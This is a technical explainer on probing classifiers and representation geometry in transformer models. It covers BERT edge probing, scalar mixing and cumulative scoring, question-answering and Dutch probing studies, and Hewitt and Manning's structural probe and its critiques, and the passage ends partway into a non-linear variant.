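# Probing classifiers and representation geometry: where task information sits in transformer layers, and how its shape changes as a decision forms

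## Transformer layers, probes and the shape of representations

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model that predicts a property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a larger neural network. The larger network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Researchers have used probes since about 2015 to find out which parts of a network contain a given kind of information. Researchers who study representation geometry treat the same vectors as points in space and measure how far apart they lie, in which directions they spread and how many dimensions they fill. Most work in both areas now concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

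### One sentence through a transformer

A tokenizer cuts the sentence "The bank of the river flooded" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google's BERT model, which became a popular subject for probing, used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. The model adds to it another vector that encodes the token's position. At this stage, "bank" in a given position has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money.

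The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which builds these layers around two kinds of block.

The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several parallel heads, each of which computes a short query, key and value vector for every token. To update "bank", a head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sentence and divides each result by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to average the value vectors. If "river" has a large weight, the updated vector at "bank" includes information from "river".

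The other block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward block, processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. It expands the vector (from 768 numbers to 3,072 in the smaller BERT), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and maps the result back to the original size.

Neither block replaces the vector that enters it. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write layer $\ell$ as

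$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

so that after $\ell$ layers

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial embedding. The vector that the model holds for one token after layer $\ell$ is that token's hidden state at layer $\ell$. The running sum itself is the residual stream, the term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use for it. The MLP output of layer $\ell$ is only the last term to enter the sum.

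The difference between the stream and the MLP output matters a good deal for measurement. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a block adds to the stream stays there unless a later block cancels it. A hidden state at layer 9 may therefore still hold something that layer 2 put there and that no later layer needs, whereas the MLP output of layer 9 holds only that block's own contribution. (The tidy sum also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. In recent decoders this step sits at the entrance to each block and does the picture little harm. In the original design, which BERT follows closely, it comes after each addition and rescales the running vector itself, so for BERT the sum is more of an idealisation.)

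The additions also explain why every layer has the same width. Two vectors can only be added if they have the same length, so Vaswani and colleagues fixed the output of every block at 512 numbers. In older, convolutional image networks, layer outputs vary in size. ResNet-50, a standard one with four groups of layers, represents an image with about 200,000 numbers after the third group and about 100,000 after the fourth. In a transformer, a probe of the same size fits every layer, and a change in the shape of the points from one layer to the next cannot come from a change in the number of dimensions.

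BERT is an encoder, so attention runs in both directions, and "bank" can draw on "river" even if "river" comes later. Its main training task picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them behind a placeholder, and has the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. GPT, Llama and most other models that generate text are decoders. A decoder blocks attention to later positions, so nothing from "river" can reach the vector at "bank" in any layer, and only the positions from "river" onwards can combine the two words. It is trained to predict the next token, which it does by multiplying the last token's final vector by an output matrix to get one score for each entry in the vocabulary. Much of the classic probing evidence comes from encoders and the newer evidence about decisions from decoders, so disagreements between the two may come from differences between the models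 rather than the methods.

A transformer layer holds one vector per token, so a researcher studying a whole sentence or prompt needs a readout, a rule that turns those vectors into one. BERT has a special classification token at the front of every input, and its final vector serves as a summary. Devlin and colleagues warn, however, that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model has been trained further on a task. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied transformers for proteins and images and took the mean over all positions. For a decoder that answers a question, the last token is the natural choice, since it alone has access to the entire prompt and the answer comes from it. These rules produce different vectors from the same layer, so a result found with one may not hold with another.

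### The layerwise probing experiment

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, gives the general form. If $f$ is the model under study and $f_\ell(x)$ is its representation of the input $x$ at layer $\ell$, a probe is a function $g$ that maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a predicted label $\hat z$. The simplest useful probe is linear:

$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b).$$

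A probe that tags words with 45 parts of speech from vectors of 768 numbers has 34,605 parameters in $W$ and $b$ together, compared with 110 million in the smaller BERT model.

A probing experiment is easy to run. Researchers freeze the model so that training the probe cannot change it. They run the model on a few thousand sentences in which annotators have labelled every word, and save each word's hidden state at each layer. They then train a separate probe on each layer's hidden states, test it on sentences it did not train on, and plot accuracy against depth. Many variants change the probe's input. In edge probing, for instance, the probe receives only the vectors for one or two spans of text and predicts a label for them.

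Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word vectors, which do not change with context. The layer-by-layer version owes much to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image networks and compared probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a linear probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of test images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at every step except one, where it rose by one percentage point, although the training objective directly depends only on the final layer's output.

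Such a curve shows that a linear classifier can extract the answer more easily with depth, not that the network gathers information about the picture. Alain and Bengio invoke the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ can be no greater than $I(X;Y)$. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it can lose information about the input but never gain any. They illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from it.

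The argument needs amending for transformers because the inequality covers all of a layer's token vectors together, while a probe usually works on only one. Attention can bring information to that position that was not there before. When a probe on the vector at "bank" gets better with depth at telling riverbanks from lenders, part of the gain may come from information that attention brought from "river", and part may come from a rearrangement of what the vector already held. The accuracy curve alone does not show how much each contributed.

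A good probe score also doesn't show that training put the information in an accessible form. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network with random weights, the error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a higher layer. A probing result therefore supports only the claim that a property is decodable from a layer, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict it from that layer's hidden states. It doesn't show that the model uses the property. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. This would be expected in a residual stream, where information stays unless a later layer removes it.

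Even the comparison between layers, which is the purpose of the experiment, can be delicate. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo for parts of speech. ELMo is a language model that predates BERT and uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. On accuracy alone the first layer is better, but only by 0.6 points, and both scores are close to the ceiling.

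### Two questions about the same points

Representation geometry can be studied without labels. When a thousand sentences are run through the model and a readout is applied, each layer yields a thousand points in a space of 768 dimensions. The geometry is the set of distances, directions, spread and dimension of those points. One of its main quantities is intrinsic dimension, roughly the smallest number of coordinates that would describe the points without losing their structure. A simpler one is neighbour overlap, the average fraction of a point's nearest neighbours at one layer that are still among its nearest neighbours at the next. In the protein models that Valeriani and colleagues studied, about half of a protein's neighbours changed at each step through the first 40% of the layers. After that, in the larger models, successive layers shared over 90% of neighbours for a long stretch.

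Probing tests whether a given label can be read from a layer's vectors, while geometry describes the shape those vectors form as points in space. Either can change without the other. Multiplying one coordinate of every vector by 100 greatly changes the distances and gives most points new neighbours, but an unconstrained linear probe can still make the same predictions by dividing the matching weight by 100. With the original vectors, shuffling the labels among the sentences reduces the probe's accuracy on new sentences to chance but leaves the geometry unchanged.

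In practice, probing and geometric analysis overlap. Valeriani and colleagues also count how many of a point's neighbours share its class, a geometric measure that needs labels and that they call a semantic probe. Some of the probing work that Belinkov reviews infers linguistic properties from distances between vectors, without training a classifier.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) argue in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* that probing research has examined what information a network represents and where, but not "how the representation geometry evolves to support decision-making". They cite this gap when explaining why they measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of 28 decoders answering multiple-choice questions.

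The claim has a modest reading and a strong one. The modest reading is that few people had measured how the shape of representations changes as a model reaches an answer, and that someone should. On the strong reading, no set of probe curves, however complete, could reveal that change. The paper's wording mostly supports the modest reading. Joshi and colleagues present their work as a complement to probing, call their evidence correlational, and acknowledge that their estimators of dimension are noisy. Geometry would be indispensable only if the strong reading were true, and that is much harder to establish.

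Advocates of probing hold that the way to learn what a layer contains is to name a property and test whether a simple classifier can predict it from the layer's representations. Advocates of geometry hold that the shape of those representations shows them reorganising as a decision forms, which such tests miss. The two groups and their critics disagree about what a probe's score means, whether each kind of task has its own layers, whether dimension estimates are reliable, whether geometry adds anything to probing, and whether the model uses what either method finds. The meaning of a probe's score is in question because Hewitt and Liang found that the ranking of ELMo's two layers reversed once they accounted for how much the probe could memorise. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) examines the reliability of dimension estimates.

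## Where BERT keeps linguistic information: layer-by-layer probing

Before large pretrained models, software that analysed language often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged each word with its part of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones labelled names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to what they refer to (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that probes could recover the results of each stage from BERT's layers in roughly the traditional order, with parts of speech lowest and coreference highest, although BERT was not designed with these stages. BERT was then among the strongest language models, and the study became a standard argument for using probes to locate information in a network.

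### Edge probing

The probing format, called edge probing, came from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), a slightly earlier paper by an overlapping team. They designed it to put very different linguistic tasks on one scale by turning each task into a list of labelled edges. An edge is a span of text, or a pair of spans, together with its label. In "Mary pushed John", the label for the pair "pushed" and "Mary" marks Mary as the one who does the pushing. The probe is given the spans and predicts only the label. A real parser must also find the spans, so its scores are not comparable with the probe's.

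The probe first combines the vectors inside each span into a single vector, using learned weights. It joins the results if there are two spans, then passes them through a small two-layer network that outputs a separate probability for every possible label. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so the rest of the sentence can help it label "Toronto" as a city or a sports team only if BERT has already moved information from those other words into the "Toronto" vector. An improvement over the plain word embeddings therefore reflects context that BERT supplied.

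The table gives an example of each of the eight tasks, with the F1 scores that Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT-large, the 24-layer version. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the share of right labels that the probe finds), shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. The first column of scores comes from word embeddings alone and the second from a weighted mix of all layers.

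| Task | Example | Embeddings only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" → noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" → verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" → subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | "Disney" → organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" → the one who acts | 76.5 | 92.3 |
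| Coreference | "Disney" and a later "it" → same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | "pushed" and "Mary" → Mary is aware of the action | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | "burst" and "pressure", where pressure caused the burst → cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Context adds 26 points for relations but fewer than five for entities, because most names refer to the same kind of thing wherever they appear. But a large gain need not reflect deep analysis, since the word "caused" is often enough to identify a cause. When the team gave an embeddings-only probe for ELMo a plain list of the words in the sentence, the probe captured more than 70% of the full model's gain on relations.

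This earlier paper compared a learned mix of all layers with a combination of the embeddings and the top layer alone. The mix scored one to three points higher on average, and for constituents in BERT-large it scored 87.0 against 80.1. Much of the useful information was evidently easier to extract below the top layer, but the overall scores didn't show at what depth.

### Two measures of depth

The first measure that Tenney, Das and Pavlick used comes from the mix itself. For a task $\tau$, the probe receives for token $i$ the vector

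$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau),$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, layer 0 is the embedding, and $\gamma_\tau$ is an overall scale. This is scalar mixing. Training sets the numbers $a_\tau$ together with the rest of the probe, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. BERT-large has 25 of them for each task, which apply to every token in every sentence. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task.

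The centre of gravity reduces these weights to one number, the average layer:

$$\bar E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}.$$

Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on layers 0 to 3 give a centre of gravity of 2.0. Very different weights can have the same centre of gravity. Equal weights on all 25 layers of BERT-large give 12, and so does a sharp peak at layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For 25 weights, this equals $\log 25$ minus the entropy of the weights. It is zero when all the weights are equal and largest when one layer has all the weight.

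Mixing weights show which layers a probe relies on when it has access to all of them. They do not show how many layers BERT needs before a label becomes predictable. A separate probe on each layer wouldn't settle that either, because the information may be spread over several layers and a later layer may discard some of it. The second measure, cumulative scoring, therefore trains one probe $P_\tau^{(\ell)}$ for each depth $\ell$, which mixes layer $\ell$ with all the layers below it. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

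$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}).$$

Successive probes have almost the same number of parameters, so a larger probe cannot explain a gain. The expected layer is the average depth of the gains:

$$\bar E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}.$$

Suppose that a model has three layers above its embeddings and that the cumulative probes score 80, 88, 92 and 93 at layers 0 to 3. The gains are 8, 4 and 1, which add up to 13. The expected layer is

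$$\frac{1 \times 8 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 1}{13} = \frac{19}{13} \approx 1.46.$$

This figure excludes the 80 points available from the embeddings and the 7 points that no probe reached, so the expected layer describes only the part of a task that context resolves. For entities in BERT-large, that part is small, about five points on the test-set scores in the table.

The expected layer is also sensitive to changes near the top of the network. If the toy model had a fourth layer that lowered F1 from 93 to 92, its gain of −1 would be multiplied by four in the numerator, and the expected layer would drop to 15/12, or 1.25. Tenney and colleagues saw such drops in F1 in BERT's last one or two layers and attributed them to overfitting, with the new layer adding distracting features. They call the measure a pseudo-expectation because F1 is not an average over individual examples.

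### The order of the tasks

In BERT-large, both the mixing weights and the cumulative scores put parts of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Their agreement is some evidence for this order because the weights come only from the training data and the scores only from held-out data. The 12-layer BERT showed the same general order, and its important layers were at about the same relative depth as in the 24-layer model.

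The other three tasks fit the sequence less well. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform and the gains continued through nearly all the layers. For entities, layer 1 was enough to resolve many examples, but smaller gains continued into the upper layers, perhaps because of finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or a country. The paper's abstract places entities between parsing and semantic roles, yet their expected layer is low.

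Weight and gains were generally concentrated in a few layers for syntactic tasks and spread across the network for semantic ones. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents semantic distinctions poorly or whether they are inherently harder to localise. An average depth is also not very informative for a task whose gains come from across the network. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, later tested the ordering statistically and judged the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

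The two measures rank the tasks in the same order but place them at different depths. Across many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest this is because most examples are easy. A probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics, as with the word "caused", which produces gains in the first few layers. Harder examples become predictable only in later layers, and they add too little to F1 to move the expected layer much.

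The mixing weights, by contrast, are the same for easy and hard examples. The highest weights fell on or just after the last layers that still improved the score, particularly where the weights were highly concentrated. Another reason may be that what earlier layers add persists in the residual stream, so a probe that relies on layer 12 for a difficult word may still have what layer 3 supplied for an easy one. Tenney and colleagues did not test that explanation, but it fits the pattern.

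Even this one study gives no single layer number for where BERT keeps syntax. Most syntactic labels are predictable from the lower third of the network, but the layers that help a probe most when it has access to all of them are higher. The order of the tasks is the same under both measures, which makes it a safer result than any particular layer number. Finding an order also depends on having enough layers to compare. When Tenney and colleagues applied scalar mixing to ELMo, which has only two layers above its word representations, the first of the two was the most informative for every task.

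Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can miss a pattern that is present. For instance, an edge probe would miss information about "Toronto" that BERT stored only at the following comma. Finding information with a probe also does not show that BERT uses it. They recommend combining probes with behavioural studies, which test a model's outputs on sentences built to isolate one phenomenon. A high score may also come partly from the probe's own ability to learn the task, a problem that control tasks address.

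### One sentence at a time

Individual sentences do not necessarily follow the average order, so Tenney and colleagues traced the cumulative probes' predictions for single sentences through the 12-layer BERT. Most labels were uninformative, since 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The team therefore selected sentences with at least two uncertain labels, meaning labels for which the most likely option's probability averaged 0.7 or less across the layers.

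One example sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". (This version of BERT lowercases all text.) The entity probe first labels "toronto" as a geopolitical entity, its usual meaning, but here it is a baseball team that someone has beaten. According to a poster on the work by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, the semantic-role probe settles by layers 2 to 3 on "toronto" as the thing that gets smoked, and the entity label changes from geopolitical entity to organisation over layers 3 to 7. A classical pipeline would have assigned the entity label first and passed any mistake to the later stages, with no chance to correct it.

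A second sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", follows the usual order more closely. "China Today" is a television network here, but probes on the early layers label "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes to organisation in layers 4 to 5. From layers 6 to 9, the role probe begins to favour the network as the one that blacked out the interview. Some cases never resolve, such as a sentence about a "petro basque" spill, where the probes narrow the entity down to either an organisation or a national or religious group from layer 3 onwards, without strongly favouring either.

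The paper describes the Toronto case as a revision, in which the semantic role leads BERT to correct its earlier entity label. The probe results are better evidence for the order of these changes than for the claim that one caused the other. The role and entity probes are separate classifiers, as are the probes at each depth, and the experiment did not alter the role information to test whether the entity label would change. The examples do show that the pipeline order holds on average rather than in every sentence, and that a word's vector keeps receiving information from the rest of the sentence after a plausible label is already available.

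### Question answering and Dutch

Later in 2019, van Aken, Winter and colleagues used the same format in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* to probe BERT models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, to answer questions about a passage. They reused the entity, coreference and relation tasks and added two more. The first was to identify the type of question the model had received, and the second was to identify whether a sentence in the passage was a supporting fact, meaning that it held information needed for the answer.

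Their probes each used only one layer, so they could show directly when a later layer had made something harder to extract. A cumulative probe cannot do this because it keeps access to every layer below. Performance on entities peaked first, coreference and relations peaked in later layers, and the ability to pick out supporting facts developed in the last layers. For the tasks the two studies share, this broadly matches the earlier order, although the measure was different and the models were trained for a practical purpose.

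Fine-tuning had little effect on probe performance on the three general tasks in most layers. The exception was the last layers of a BERT-large model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several places in the text. Probes on these layers were much worse at labeling entities and coreference than probes on the same layers of the original model. Van Aken and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning replaces general information in the last layers with information for selecting the answer.

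The effect of fine-tuning on the question-type probe depended on the task. Fine-tuning on SQuAD, which consists of natural questions about Wikipedia articles, raised the probe's score from layer 5 onwards. Fine-tuning on bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles in which sentence patterns give away the possible answers, lowered it. Question type thus became easier to decode only when the task called for it. This is still a correlation, but it ties the probe score more closely to the model's task than a score from an unmodified BERT does.

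The supporting-fact results are consistent with this. The probe never reached high accuracy on the HotpotQA model, and the model scored only 56.8 on a version of the dataset with distracting passages, compared with 66.0 for an older baseline. The probe's accuracy looked decent even in the first five layers, where it only predicted the more common answer.

Van Aken and colleagues also projected the token vectors of individual examples into two dimensions and described four phases. Tokens first group by topic, then entities move closer to related words in the passage, then the question moves towards its supporting facts, and finally the answer separates from everything else. For the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", the second phase brings "detention" together with "schools" and the names of countries, and the last separates "detention" from the other tokens. The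 probing curves broadly support this sequence. The plots are weaker evidence because they show selected examples and reduce many hundreds of dimensions to two. The team checked the groups by running a clustering algorithm on the full vectors, but chose the number of clusters to match the groups already seen in the plots.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the order was specific to English. They used four Dutch tasks to probe two 12-layer models, the Dutch BERTje and multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. They trained a single-layer probe and a cumulative probe for every layer, and found a roughly similar progression in both models. The mixing weights for parts of speech and dependencies hardly changed between Wikipedia articles and news text, which suggests that the curves do not depend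 much on the dataset.

The weights rose to a peak and then fell towards the top of the network. De Vries and colleagues suggest that BERT, which is trained to reproduce words, has to turn general features back into particular words in its last layers. The peaks came consistently earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. The team suggests that a vocabulary shared by so many languages needs more layers for that conversion, but they did not test this. They also describe the English order as having entities before dependency parsing, whereas Tenney and colleagues' abstract puts entities after it. The position of entities is hard to determine because Tenney and colleagues found a low expected layer for them but also a weak concentration of mixing weights in high layers.

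De Vries and colleagues also broke down part-of-speech tagging by word class. All 26 single-layer probes, 13 for each model, correctly tagged the same 85% of words in their Wikipedia test set, so the differences between layers came from the other 1,720 words. Closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, which rarely gain new members, became easier to identify until about layer 6 and then mostly stayed at that level. Among the open classes, nouns became identifiable early, while verbs kept getting easier to identify for more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

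The predicted tag for a single word could also change back and forth between layers. In one sentence, the BERTje probes correctly tagged the Dutch word "maar" ("but") as a conjunction at most layers but tagged it as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10. The multilingual probes made the same mistake from layer 3 to layer 7. An accuracy curve that peaks in the middle layers averages over all these patterns, so the best layer for parts of speech overall may be a poor one for a particular tag. De Vries and colleagues therefore advise anyone extracting features from a frozen BERT to combine several layers instead of choosing the one with the highest score.

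## Syntax trees as distances: the structural probe

An edge probe is given the right pair of words and only has to label the relation between them, so its score doesn't show whether a layer encodes a sentence's whole parse tree, including which words are related. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for the whole tree. They proposed that one linear map, the same for every sentence, transforms a layer's word vectors so that the distances between them match distances in the parse tree. The structural probe learns this map from annotated sentences, so it is as supervised as any edge probe, but a good score supports the claim that the layer's geometry reflects the tree.

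### Distance and depth in a tree

A dependency parse connects the words of a sentence in a tree. One word is the root, usually the main verb, and every other word depends on exactly one word, its head. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's companion blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is the subject of "was", so they are one link apart despite the five words between them. "Store" is right next to "was" but four links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef".

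The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction and type of its links, because connecting every pair at distance 1 rebuilds it. The distances also matter for grammar, because an English verb agrees with its subject, the noun closest to it in the tree, even when another noun comes between them in the sentence.

The probe consists of a single matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and as many columns as the hidden states have dimensions. For two words with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, the predicted tree distance is the squared distance between them after the map:

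$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these values close to the true tree distances $d_T$ across all sentences $s$ in a parsed corpus:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \Big|.$$

If the map put "store" and "was" at a squared distance of 3.4, that pair would add an error of 0.6. Dividing by $|s|^2$, the number of pairs in a sentence of $|s|$ words, averages the error over each sentence's pairs and stops long sentences from dominating.

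The predicted distances are never exact whole numbers, so connecting the pairs of words at distance 1 would not produce the tree. Hewitt and Manning instead compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm, a standard way to find it, starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a word already in the tree and one still outside.

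The links in this tree are undirected. To determine their direction, a second probe learns its own map $B$ so that the squared length $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ approximates a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

### Why squared distance suits trees

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and they left the reason open. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, credit a 2019 paper by Coenen and colleagues with a theoretical motivation based on embedding trees in Euclidean space. The basic construction is short. Place the root at the origin, give each link its own unit vector at right angles to all the others, and place each word at the sum of the unit vectors on its path from the root. For the chain in the example sentence, this gives

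$$\begin{aligned}
\text{was} &= 0\\
\text{chef} &= e_1\\
\text{ran} &= e_1+e_2\\
\text{to} &= e_1+e_2+e_3\\
\text{store} &= e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4.
\end{aligned}$$

The difference between "store" and "was" is $e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4$. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is $1+1+1+1=4$, the number of links between the words. The difference between "to" and "chef" is $e_2+e_3$, with squared length 2. Subtracting the vectors for any two words cancels the links that their paths from the root share, and leaves one unit vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each link between them. The squared length of a word's own vector is its depth, so "store", which lies four links below the root, has squared length 4.

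Ordinary distance would give 2 for "store" and "was". Placing the five words at equal steps along a straight line would fix this for the chain alone, but no placement works once the tree branches. "Chef" has three neighbours, "The", "ran" and "was", each of which should be 1 away from it and 2 away from the others. If "The" and "ran" are 2 apart and each is 1 from "chef", then "chef" lies halfway between them. Likewise, "chef" lies halfway between "The" and "was". That puts "ran" and "was" at the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

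The exact construction needs a separate dimension for every link, so a sentence of 50 words needs 49 dimensions. A trained probe can only approximate this construction, because it must use the same map for every sentence in the language. Taking the square root after training changes the predicted values but not their order, so the spanning tree stays the same.

### ELMo and BERT against the baselines

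Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with parse trees. They compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines that contain useful clues for a parser but cannot parse:

- a chain that connects each word to the next
- ELMo's word embeddings, which hold no context and not even the word's position
- averages of those embeddings across the sentence, in which a word's weight halves with each step away
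- the same embeddings after a recurrent layer of ELMo's size with random weights

In the table, "links" is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true links that the predicted tree contains. The distance and depth columns give Spearman correlations, which measure how closely the order of the predicted values matches the true order. "Root" is the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe finds the root.

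| Representation | Links (UUAS) | Distance correlation | Root | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo embeddings | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted averages | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
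| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The most informative comparison is between ELMo's first layer and the random layer, which has the same capacity but no training and recovers 17 points fewer links. On inspection, most of the random layer's gain over the plain chain came from simple departures from word order. The probe therefore cannot learn to parse from just any representation that mixes in context. Hewitt and Manning did not run a matching test with a randomly initialised BERT, so the argument is less direct for BERT. It helps that they developed the hypothesis while studying recurrent models like ELMo and then applied it to BERT unchanged.

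The structural probe works best on BERT's middle layers, which are layer 7 of 12 in the smaller model and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in the larger. This matches the mixing weights in Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing study but not their gains in score, which came mostly in lower layers. A plausible reason is that recovering all the distances in a tree requires the long, difficult links as well as the easy ones.

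The matrix $B$ can project the hidden states into far fewer dimensions than their original 768 or 1,024, since recovery of links stopped improving once $k$ reached 64 or 128. With $k=64$, a probe on BERT-large has 65,536 parameters, compared with just over a million for the square matrices behind the table. Hewitt and Manning found it curious that all three models needed about the same rank, and left the reason for later work. The orthogonal construction suggests that the number of dimensions needed may depend on how many links a sentence has rather than on the model.

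### Is the structural probe just a weak parser?

Parsing researchers already had ways to learn a tree from word vectors, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues asked why a probe should need a new one. They kept the matrix $B$ and its distance function but replaced the training loss with that of a structured perceptron, an established type of parser:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j).$$

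The first term is the total length of the links in the true tree $t$, and the second is the total length of the shortest tree that the current distances allow. The loss is zero when the two trees match. The parser can succeed by placing linked words close together and all other words far apart, without getting the distance between "store" and "was" right.

On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 points more in English. The structural probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend scoring by recovered links (UUAS) because that measure is better understood, and they say anyone who proposes a new measure should have to justify it. When they converted each method's distances into a tree and recounted the distances along that tree, the difference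 in correlation almost disappeared, with a mean of 0.0006 in the parser's favour.

Hewitt and Manning anticipated part of this objection. They expected a more powerful probe to parse better, and said they were testing an "extremely strict notion" of syntax, in which the vector space encodes the distance between every pair of words. The original distance correlation is the relevant measure for that hypothesis, because the recounted distances come from the predicted tree and no longer describe the vectors. But the parser is a better measure of how much of the tree is decodable. The 11-point gap shows that the structural probe can miss links that a map of exactly the same form would find.

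White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, challenged the restriction to linear maps. Their best variant uses a radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the squared distance with

$$2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

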